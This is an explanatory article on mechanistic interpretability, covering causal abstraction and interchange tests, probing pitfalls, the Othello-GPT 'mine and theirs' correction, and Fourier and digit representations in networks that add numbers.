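# Why first hypotheses about neural network algorithms were wrong, and what corrected them

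## What is a hypothesis about a network's algorithm, and how is it tested?

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, its training data and the procedure that adjusts its numerical weights. They do not choose the algorithm that the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs, and they usually do not know what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Researchers generally start with a hypothesis, such as that the network sorts a list before checking it, or that it adds the units and carries the one. They then run experiments on the network's internals, and the results support the hypothesis or count against it.

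Several such guesses were reasonable when researchers made them but turned out to be wrong or only partly right. The well-documented cases concern networks that predict moves in the board game Othello, add numbers, answer calendar questions, combine permutations, or complete a sentence with the right name. For calendar questions, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports ordinary base-10 addition inside the language model Llama.

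### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in these cases are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or moves in a game, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

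stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of everything written so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

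Attention heads move information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can see, then copies a transformed mixture of their contents into the stream at the current position. Where a head reads from and what it copies are separate calculations, so researchers can study each on its own.

Each layer has a block of neurons after its attention heads, called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Neurons work on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its own fixed vector by this activation and adds the product to the stream.

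A variable, meaning a quantity that the network computes and uses, often has no neuron to itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that one neuron may respond strongly to several things that look unrelated to a human. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status either, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would give exactly the same behaviour. So researchers usually look for a variable in a direction, which is a particular weighted combination of many numbers.

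### What it means to "implement" an algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that every weight and activation in a trained network can be inspected. People still lack a description of the network at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, between the raw numbers and the record of inputs and outputs. Such a description can be a "just-so" story, which fits the network's behaviour but has no connection with its internals. Matching outputs cannot rule this out, because many different algorithms produce the same outputs.

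Causal abstraction is a formal way to state a hypothesis about a network's algorithm. A researcher writes the algorithm as a graph in which earlier variables determine later ones, and pairs each intermediate variable with a place in the network. Saying that the network implements the algorithm then means that changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network must lead to the same output.

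*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, here called *a*, *b* and *c*. A person might add the first two and then the third, so the first hypothesis is that the network stores *a* + *b* at some location L and then adds *c*. An interchange test of this hypothesis has four steps.

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
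2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at L. Under the hypothesis they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite L with the recording and let the rest of the computation go on as usual.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's own answer when *a* + *b* is set to 9 and *c* is still 3, which is 12.

An output of 6 would count against the hypothesis, because the swap would have made no difference. An output of 12 would fit it, but would also fit the hypothesis that the network adds *b* and *c* first and L holds that sum. In that case, the swap would bring in 5 + 6 = 11, the network would add the 1 it already had, and the output would again be 12. The two hypotheses give the same output because the two inputs differ by the same amount in the first and third places. Taking the recording from (4, 5, 9) instead would distinguish the hypotheses.

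| What L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 15 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 18 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

This is why the definition requires agreement on every pair of inputs. Three digits from 0 to 9 give a thousand inputs and a million ordered pairs, and the location that supposedly holds *c* needs its own test.

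Real networks rarely match a hypothesized algorithm in every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of tested pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. Because a variable may lie along a direction, they often use distributed alignment search, which learns from examples which directions to swap. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a sound explanation, but that even very high accuracy is not sufficient, because the search can combine directions that play unrelated roles in the network's normal operation.

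### Probes, ablation, patching and faithfulness

An interchange test requires an algorithm explicit enough to predict an output, but much of the evidence in the field comes from tools that don't require the algorithm to be that explicit.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read a variable from a network's activations; a linear probe uses only a weighted sum. A successful probe shows that those activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues applied both probes and interchange tests to BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge how one sentence relates logically to another. Probes could read the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location examined, but interchange tests found only a few locations where that relation affected the answer in the predicted way.

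**Ablation** removes a component or replaces its output with a constant or an average. If performance drops, the network depended on that component for those inputs. The drop does not show what the component computes, and it may occur partly because ablation put the network in an unnatural state. If performance does not drop, that is only weak evidence that the network does not use the component, since another component may supply the same information.

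**Activation patching** copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying an activation from the Italian prompt into the French one moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation carries information that differs between the prompts. The experiment cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. An interchange test is a stricter form of activation patching in which the output must match the one the hypothesized algorithm specifies in advance.

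**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. A circuit is a subset of components thought to carry out the task. To measure its faithfulness, researchers commonly replace all activations outside the circuit with reference values and see how much of the original performance remains. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to check that ablating the circuit damages the behaviour, and they estimate that circuits usually explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour. A high score shows that the circuit's components are enough for the inputs tested, but not what each component computes.

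### Where first hypotheses come from

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to interpreting a network. Working top-down, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Working bottom-up, the researcher first isolates the relevant components and then assigns them a meaning. The paper describes how researchers propose candidate interpretations as "highly ad hoc".

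The obvious hypotheses are the textbook solution and the way people do the task, which are often the same. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, point out that people can propose a procedure for two-digit addition because they have mastered addition. Nobody can do the same for a network that predicts how proteins fold. In the BERT study, the hypothesis came from the same system of natural logic that had generated the dataset's correct answers. Hypotheses of this kind are precise enough to test and are known to solve the problem, but the fact that a solution works gives little reason to think that training found it.

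Hypotheses also come from results on smaller networks. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers. They hoped to find patterns that would carry over to larger models. This depends on what Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar circuits recur across models and tasks. If it holds only in part, a correct result from a small network can lead to a wrong first hypothesis about a large one.

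Bottom-up work draws on patterns in the activations. A researcher collects the inputs that activate a component most strongly and looks for what they share. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that interpreters may project familiar concepts onto a model that uses unfamiliar ones. It cites work on BERT in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which text dataset the examples came from. Probes can find only concepts that somebody already had in mind, because someone has to label their training data. Such guesses can still be useful starting points, but the same review calls it regrettably commonplace for researchers in the field to treat hypotheses as conclusions before validating them.

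### Four ways a hypothesis can fail

Researchers may hypothesize that a network uses one variable when it uses a closely related one. For example, they looked for the colour of each disc in a network trained on Othello games, but the network tracked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. Related variables share information, so a test for the wrong one can partly succeed, and researchers can easily conclude that the hypothesis is right and the measurement is noisy.

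A hypothesis can get a network's outputs right and its steps wrong. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model GPT-2 to evaluate the logical formula "(*p* and *q*) or *r*", where each letter stands for a comparison between two input tokens. The formula "(*p* or *r*) and (*q* or *r*)" always has the same truth value. Since the training data contained only inputs and final answers, the network could have learned either procedure, and testing its outputs could not reveal which. Only the first procedure computes "*p* and *q*" as an intermediate variable, so testing which one the network uses requires intervening inside it.

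A hypothesis can be incomplete, holding for some inputs and failing for others. Li and colleagues deliberately tested a crude hypothesis on the same network, that a certain location in the seventh layer held the final answer. Interchange intervention accuracy was about 0.78, which was clearly above chance but hard to interpret. They then grouped the inputs by which ones could stand in for each other in the swap. In most of the group where the hypothesis worked well, "*p* and *q*" was false. The answer was then simply *r*, so a location that tracked only *r* looked as if it held the whole answer. When "*p* and *q*" was true, the answer was no longer simply *r*. The middling score came from a variable missing from the hypothesis, which averaging over all inputs had hidden.

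**An account may be true of only some trained networks.** Sun and Toneva worked out six ways for a transformer to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They built a network for each method and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored at least 96 per cent, so accuracy did not reveal which method a network used. Networks that nobody designed by hand can also do the same task in different ways. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". According to earlier studies that Sun and Toneva cite, the small and medium versions of GPT-2 do this with one circuit, while the Pythia models, a separate family, use a different circuit that is consistent across their sizes. An account of the GPT-2 circuit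 can therefore be entirely correct for GPT-2 but false as an account of how language models in general complete the sentence.

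## Why did researchers look for black and white discs when the network tracked "mine" and "theirs"?

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 by 8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then flip to that colour. One move can flip discs several squares away, and a disc may flip many times in a game, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

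Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used Othello to test whether a network trained only to continue sequences also learns about what produces them. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of the squares played, with no description of the board, colours or rules.

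After training, the network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorization cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained a network without any game that opened on C5, which removed a quarter of the possible games, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

### The evidence for a non-linear board

A network that reliably finds legal Othello moves might be keeping track of the board. To check, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the residual stream whether each square was black, white or empty. Those labels seemed obvious because people see the board that way, and a short program can compute them from the moves.

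Linear probes got at least 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than their error of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent.

A non-linear probe might be powerful enough to work out the board by itself. Li and colleagues had a good answer to the simplest version of this worry. On an untrained network, the probes still got more than 25 per cent of squares wrong, so they could not have been rebuilding the whole board from leftover traces of the moves.

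They also tested whether the network used the information the probes read. They picked a square and adjusted the stream in small steps until the probe reported a different colour there. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, then checked which moves the network predicted. They counted as errors the legal moves on the altered board that the network missed and the illegal ones it included. The edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 in 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 in another 1,000 that no legal game could reach.

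The natural reading was that the network stores the board in a non-linear form and uses it to choose moves. Li and colleagues wrote that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This would have been awkward for researchers, who usually look for variables along directions in the residual stream.

### A neuron that swapped colours on alternate moves

Neel Nanda proposed the alternative in March 2023 in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a write-up of about 20 hours of work. He saw two possible explanations for why only non-linear probes succeeded. The network might store the board non-linearly, or it might store simpler variables linearly, from which the probe computed the colours. He leaned towards the second explanation, but counted the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

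He found the answer while studying a much narrower question. He took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, which turned a square he calls C0 (his numbering starts from zero) from a legal next move into an illegal one. He then used activation patching to see which neurons accounted for the difference. Copying the activation of a single neuron, number 1393 in layer 5, from the original run into the altered run restored 75 per cent of the network's score for C0.

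To see what this neuron responded to, Nanda collected the 30 positions, out of 3,000, in which it was most active. Some had a black disc on D1 and a white disc on E2, and others had the reverse. Within a game the neuron tended to fire on every other move, on the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others. When he reversed the colours on alternate moves, he saw that D1 always held a disc of the player who had just moved, and E2 a disc of the player about to move.

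C0, D1 and E2 lie next to each other on a diagonal. If C0 is empty, D1 is the opponent's and E2 is mine, I can play on C0 and trap the disc on D1. The neuron does raise the score for C0. Nearly all its strong activations occurred in positions with this pattern, but the pattern also occurred in positions where the activation was negative, so the rule did not fully explain even this one neuron.

The rule suggests why a network would track "mine" and "theirs". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and if every disc's colour is reversed, white has exactly the moves that black had before. With "mine" and "theirs", the network can use one rule about C0, D1 and E2 for both players. With black and white, it would need two rules and have to keep track of which one applied. Nanda later noticed that another researcher had made the same observation about networks that play Go.

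He next trained one linear probe on odd moves and another on even moves, still with the labels black, white and empty. He tested them only on the middle part of the game, where each probe was almost perfect on its own half of the moves. The odd-move probe also worked fairly well on even moves if he swapped its answers for black and white, and the two probes had learned nearly opposite directions.

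### Why no weighted sum finds "black"

Suppose a square holds a black disc for four moves in a row. Let *m* be the "mine" coordinate, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *s* be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then *m* changes sign every move even though the disc stays black, and a white disc gives the opposite sequence.

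| Move | Player to move | *s* | *m* for a black disc | *m* for a white disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | white | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | black | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | white | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe for "black" can use both numbers. Its score is

score = *a* × *m* + *b* × *s* + *c*

where training sets *a*, *b* and *c*, and a positive score means "black". Over any two consecutive moves, *m* and *s* both average zero, so the score averages *c*, whatever colour the disc is. To be right every time, the score must be positive at every move for a black disc, which requires *c* to be greater than zero. It must also be negative at every move for a white disc, which requires *c* to be less than zero. No choice of the three numbers does both, however much data the probe gets.

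A linear probe can read a disc's colour on odd moves alone, because *s* is always +1 there, so *m* is +1 for black and −1 for white. On even moves the signs are reversed, which is why Nanda's two probes pointed in nearly opposite directions.

A non-linear probe can deal with all the moves at once. The colour is the product *m* × *s*, and two hidden neurons are enough to compute it:

colour = ReLU(*m* + *s*) + ReLU(−*m* − *s*) − 1

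The ReLU function turns negative values into zero. If *m* and *s* are equal, one of the two terms is 2 and the other is 0, so the result is +1, which means black. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1, which means white.

Nanda guessed that the 2022 probes had learned something like this. If so, their low error rate correctly indicated what information the stream contained but was misleading about its form, because the probes read two variables and computed a third. The check on an untrained network could not reveal this, because such a network has no "mine" coordinate for a probe to start from. The check could only rule out that the probes did the whole computation themselves, not that they did the last step.

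The edits could not reveal the mistake either. The player to move is fixed in each position, so when it is black's turn, making E6 black is the same change as making it "mine". Edits that targeted the wrong variable therefore still produced the right board, and the network's moves changed as predicted.

The linear probes' error rate of 20 per cent was also misleading because it looked like an imprecise reading of the board, when a probe can get close to that rate without detecting any colours. Guessing "empty" every time gives an error rate of 47 per cent. A probe that identified every occupied square but chose the colour at random would halve that to about 23.5 per cent. Occupied squares are easy to identify, because a square stays occupied once somebody has played there.

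*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared linear probes that had only a record of where discs had been placed, ignoring all flips, with probes that also had the network's activations. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for black and white, but raised it by 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs". So the linear probes of 2022 were probably reading little more than the list of moves.

### Tests of the new labels

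Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more thoroughly on the original network. They trained a single linear probe on all moves, with labels that depended on whose turn it was, and compared it with the earlier kinds of probe.

| Method | Labels | Accuracy at its best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Most common colour for that square and move, no probe | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
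| Linear probe | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear probe | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear probe | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

Linear probes did better with "mine" and "theirs" than the more powerful nonlinear probes had done with black and white. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also found that "mine" and "theirs" worked better in an eight-layer network they had trained themselves. Their linear probes never exceeded 76 per cent accuracy with black and white, but reached 99.5 per cent with "mine" and "theirs".

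Nanda had already made a first test of whether the network uses the new variable. He reversed the sign of one square's "mine" coordinate after layer 4. His first edit worked, but others needed a different layer or a larger change, and he called this the weakest part of his investigation.

Nanda and colleagues then ran 1,000 test cases, using the 2022 paper's measure of error. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the probe's "mine" direction to the stream at each layer. This cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the older method of adjusting the stream step by step. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

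This result supports the new labels more strongly than the accuracy figures do. Adding the same direction whoever is to move can work only if later layers use that direction in the same way for both players. No direction for "black" would work, because the required change would reverse sign with every move. Nanda and colleagues also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits a network that classifies discs as "mine" or "theirs".

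*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network holds a second copy of the board elsewhere in the stream. A linear probe was 99.4 per cent accurate after layer 5. Once the directions it used were zeroed out, a newly trained probe was only 33 per cent accurate, no better than guessing among three labels. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a non-linear one.

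Before these tests, the evidence left room for disagreement. Nanda learned afterwards that Wattenberg had discussed the 2022 result with Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 framework for transformer circuits with Elhage. Olah had predicted on record that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the representation was truly non-linear. Olah turned out to be right. A general expectation of linearity was a good reason to keep looking, but the neuron led Nanda to the particular variables. Even then, he thought of them as the colours of the "next" and "previous" player until Olah suggested "my" and "their" colour.

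### When a readable board is not used

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, with as few as one layer, and tested whether these used the board too. They took a position with two possible moves and ran the network on one of them. They then changed the stream so that the probe's output matched the board the other move would have produced. If the network was using the board, its scores for the following move should shift towards its scores after the other move.

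On average over 50 games, this worked well in the middle layers of the eight-layer network, especially early in the game. It had no visible effect in the last two layers, even though probes were about as accurate there as in any other layer. A network with four layers and a single attention head behaved much like the eight-layer one.

In the one-layer networks, changing the board made little difference to the predicted moves. Yet even the smallest played legal moves about 95 per cent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from the one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the large network, where it was right for 91 per cent of squares. Hazineh and colleagues conclude that shallow networks encode the board but do not use it.

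That conclusion needs some care, because the test could hardly have come out positive. A one-layer network converts the stream into scores right after its only layer, so it has no later layer that could read an altered board and compute new legal moves.

Even the large network may not always depend on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares could first be read correctly with the layer at which the network first had all the legal moves right. From about move 30 onwards, the network often had the moves right at an earlier layer, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares are left. Editing the network's representation of the board still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11 in this part of the game, so the network had not stopped using it.

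*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's internal vectors to another's. For most pairs of models, the mapped vectors were very similar to the other model's, with similarity scores between about 70 and 97 per cent.

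Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes gave. It is weaker evidence about the form of that board, because they did not test "mine" and "theirs" against black and white in these models, and two networks could have similar vectors because both record which squares players have used. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games each. On random games, models with that much training still chose an illegal move between 27 and 38 per cent of the time, so despite their similar vectors, they had not yet learned the rules reliably.

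### How far was the first result wrong?

Most of the 2022 paper has held up. Othello-GPT does track the board, and its representation of the board does affect its moves. No linear probe can read black and white from the stream across all moves, either. Nanda and colleagues are right that their results "do not contradict" the earlier work on these points. But the paper was wrong to describe the network's representation as "nonlinear in an essential way", because the non-linearity came from the choice of labels.

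Arguably, neither description is more correct, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. Nanda and colleagues illustrate a similar problem with an example from Wattenberg, in which a network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Researchers could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law. Nanda and colleagues conclude that what counts as a natural variable "may be in the eye of the beholder".

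For Othello-GPT, at least, experiments can test which description matches the information that later parts of the network use, and the results favour "mine" and "theirs". Whichever colour is to move, neuron 1393 responds to ownership, and adding one fixed direction to the activations changes a disc's owner in the network's representation. Researchers could still predict the effect of an edit using black and white, but they would need different rules for odd and even moves.

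The new description may be incomplete, because separate probes for each square treat "mine on D1" and "mine on E2" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) starts from the premise that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and looks for structure that the separate directions share.

David Bau, another author of the 2022 paper, now teaches the case as an example of how to do probing wrong. In his slides, Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), he gives the original accuracies, adds "We needed to use MLPs to make the point", and asks students what is wrong with this. In a lecture recorded in February 2026 (transcript from Bau Lab, 2026), he blames a "human bias" about how the network would represent the board. He had expected a linear probe to work, and Kenneth Li, the first author, had tried hard to find one. Bau regrets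 that they never tried the probes on a subset of the moves, since testing every other move would have been enough.

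## Which number variables do networks use when they add?

In the Othello case, researchers looked for the right information under the wrong labels. The same can happen with numbers, because a number has a size, decimal digits and a remainder after division by any other number, and each of these is used in a different way of adding. People add digits column by column, carrying where necessary. In modular addition, where counting starts again from zero at a fixed number called the modulus, they usually add as normal and subtract the modulus if the sum reaches or exceeds it. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, and 9 − 7 is 2, so 5 + 4 equals 2 modulo 7.

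Small transformers trained on modular addition use angles to add. A large language model uses ordinary decimal addition to work out which month comes six months after August, although the earlier result had made angles the natural guess.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The model soon got all of these right, but it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

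Using digits and carries made less sense for the network than it does for a person, because the network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 41 has two digits or comes after 40. The method it learned uses a few frequencies, each of the form *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, where *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number. The method has three steps for each frequency.

1. Turn the inputs *a* and *b* into the angles *wa* and *wb*, stored as the sine and cosine of each.
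2. Combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for *a* + *b*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

3. Give each candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The attention heads and neurons carry out the second step approximately. The third step is easier because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants for each candidate, so the score is a weighted sum of two numbers the network already has.

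The score reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) is a whole number of turns. If *p* is prime, as 113 is, only the correct answer meets this condition. The network doesn't need to check whether *a* + *b* has reached *p*, because angles repeat after a full turn.

For addition modulo 7 with *k* = 1, the circle is divided into seven steps of 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Adding these angles gives 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the angle for 2. The scores are as follows.

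| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

One frequency would be enough if the network computed perfectly, but the margin between right and wrong answers would be small. Modulo 113, some wrong answer scores 0.998 on any single frequency, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a slight error could change the result. Using several frequencies makes the margin much larger. For example, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998 with *k* = 14, because 14 × 8/113 is almost one turn, but −0.99 with *k* = 35. If the five frequencies that this network uses had equal weight, that answer would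 score 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the correct one.

### How Fourier analysis revealed the angles

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. The network begins with a table that gives each of the 113 numbers a vector with 128 coordinates, so each coordinate has a list of 113 values. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of each of 56 possible frequencies each list contained. They found appreciable amounts of only six frequencies in the table, whereas an arbitrary table would contain some of every frequency. They called the periodicity "surprising". Later parts of the network used five of the six frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

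The researchers traced the same frequencies through to the output, because a pattern in the input table does not show how the network uses it. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula made from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the neurons' activity matched cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), as the second step requires. A weighted sum of the five final cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores.

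Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's loss, a measure of its error. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the signal was not helping the network answer.

The particular frequencies are not special. *Progress measures* is the first of several studies of this task, and its transformers used between three and eight frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Some networks also combine the angles in a different way, nicknamed the "pizza".

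A Fourier transform can make a simple representation look complicated if it takes the numbers in the wrong order, as the wrong variables did in Othello-GPT. When researchers applied the usual transform to networks trained on modular multiplication, they found every frequency, which suggested that the networks used a more obscure method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of transform. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For example, 3 × 6 is 3¹ × 3³ = 3⁴, which is 4. When the numbers are arranged around a circle in this order, multiplication is also a rotation, and the networks' input tables contain only a few frequencies.

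### Digits and Fourier features in language models

Language models learn from text in which people write numbers in decimal, so digits are a more plausible guess for these models. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, first looked at the mistakes models make. If Llama 3 8B stored a number as a single quantity with some noise, its wrong answers should mostly be close to the right one. But when it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

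They then trained probes to read each digit from the model's activations as a position on a circle, and tested them on numbers the probes had not seen. The probes got every digit right 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Probes that read digits in most other bases were right at most 20 per cent of the time, and probes that read the whole number from a single circle were right less than 1 per cent of the time. Llama has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so it must have learned the digits of those numbers rather than read them off the input.

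Editing the digits worked less well. Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change 375 to 325. The model gave the intended number in only 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. An edit based on the number's overall size succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, so the digit circles do affect the output. But Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may have other representations of the number that the edit leaves unchanged.

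In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) described similar models in terms of waves. They trained GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Fourier analysis of each layer's contribution to the answer revealed strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, as well as slower waves. For 15 + 93, the slower waves favoured all numbers near the correct answer, 108, while a wave of period 2 favoured even numbers and one of period 10 favoured numbers ending in 8.

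To test this division of labour, Zhou and colleagues filtered out the slow waves from the neurons. Accuracy fell to 36 per cent, and wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. When they instead filtered out the fast waves from the attention heads, accuracy fell to 78 per cent and wrong answers were off by less than 6.

These two descriptions overlap, and for the units digit they are identical. A Fourier feature of period 10 represents a number *x* by cos(2π*x*/10) and sin(2π*x*/10). Numbers with the same last digit differ by a multiple of 10, which is a whole number of turns, so 8, 108 and 328 all have the same position on the circle. A circular probe for the units digit is therefore a probe for period 10. Periods 2 and 5 together carry the same information. For example, an even number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 8.

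A feature of period 100 matches the tens digit only approximately. It turns by 3.6 degrees each time the number goes up by one, while a circle for the tens digit would stay still from 30 to 39 and then jump by 36 degrees at 40. The two angles are never far apart, so a probe trained to find one will pick up much of the other.

A model that fits either description need not add as people do. Adding 17 and 5 by column requires a carry, because the tens digit of the answer depends on the units. A model with Fourier features can handle each period separately. It can move the period-10 angle to the position for 2 and the period-100 angle to the position for 22, with no carry between them. Researchers have proposed two accounts of how language models combine the numbers, one based on a helix and the other on a large set of simple rules.

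There is clearer evidence that the periods come from pretraining on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch, it developed no strong fast waves. It was right 94 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2, trained in the same way, reached only 54 per cent. Its accuracy rose to 100 per cent, for all five random seeds, when it was given number vectors from a model already trained on text, which already contained periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

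A strong wave does not prove that a model can use the corresponding remainder. A probe needs the wave to read the remainder, but the wave alone is not enough. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that different kinds of language model develop the same periods, but that probes read remainders from some of them much more accurately than from others.

### Circles for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same for the months. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Grouping similar directions revealed the planes that contain these circles.

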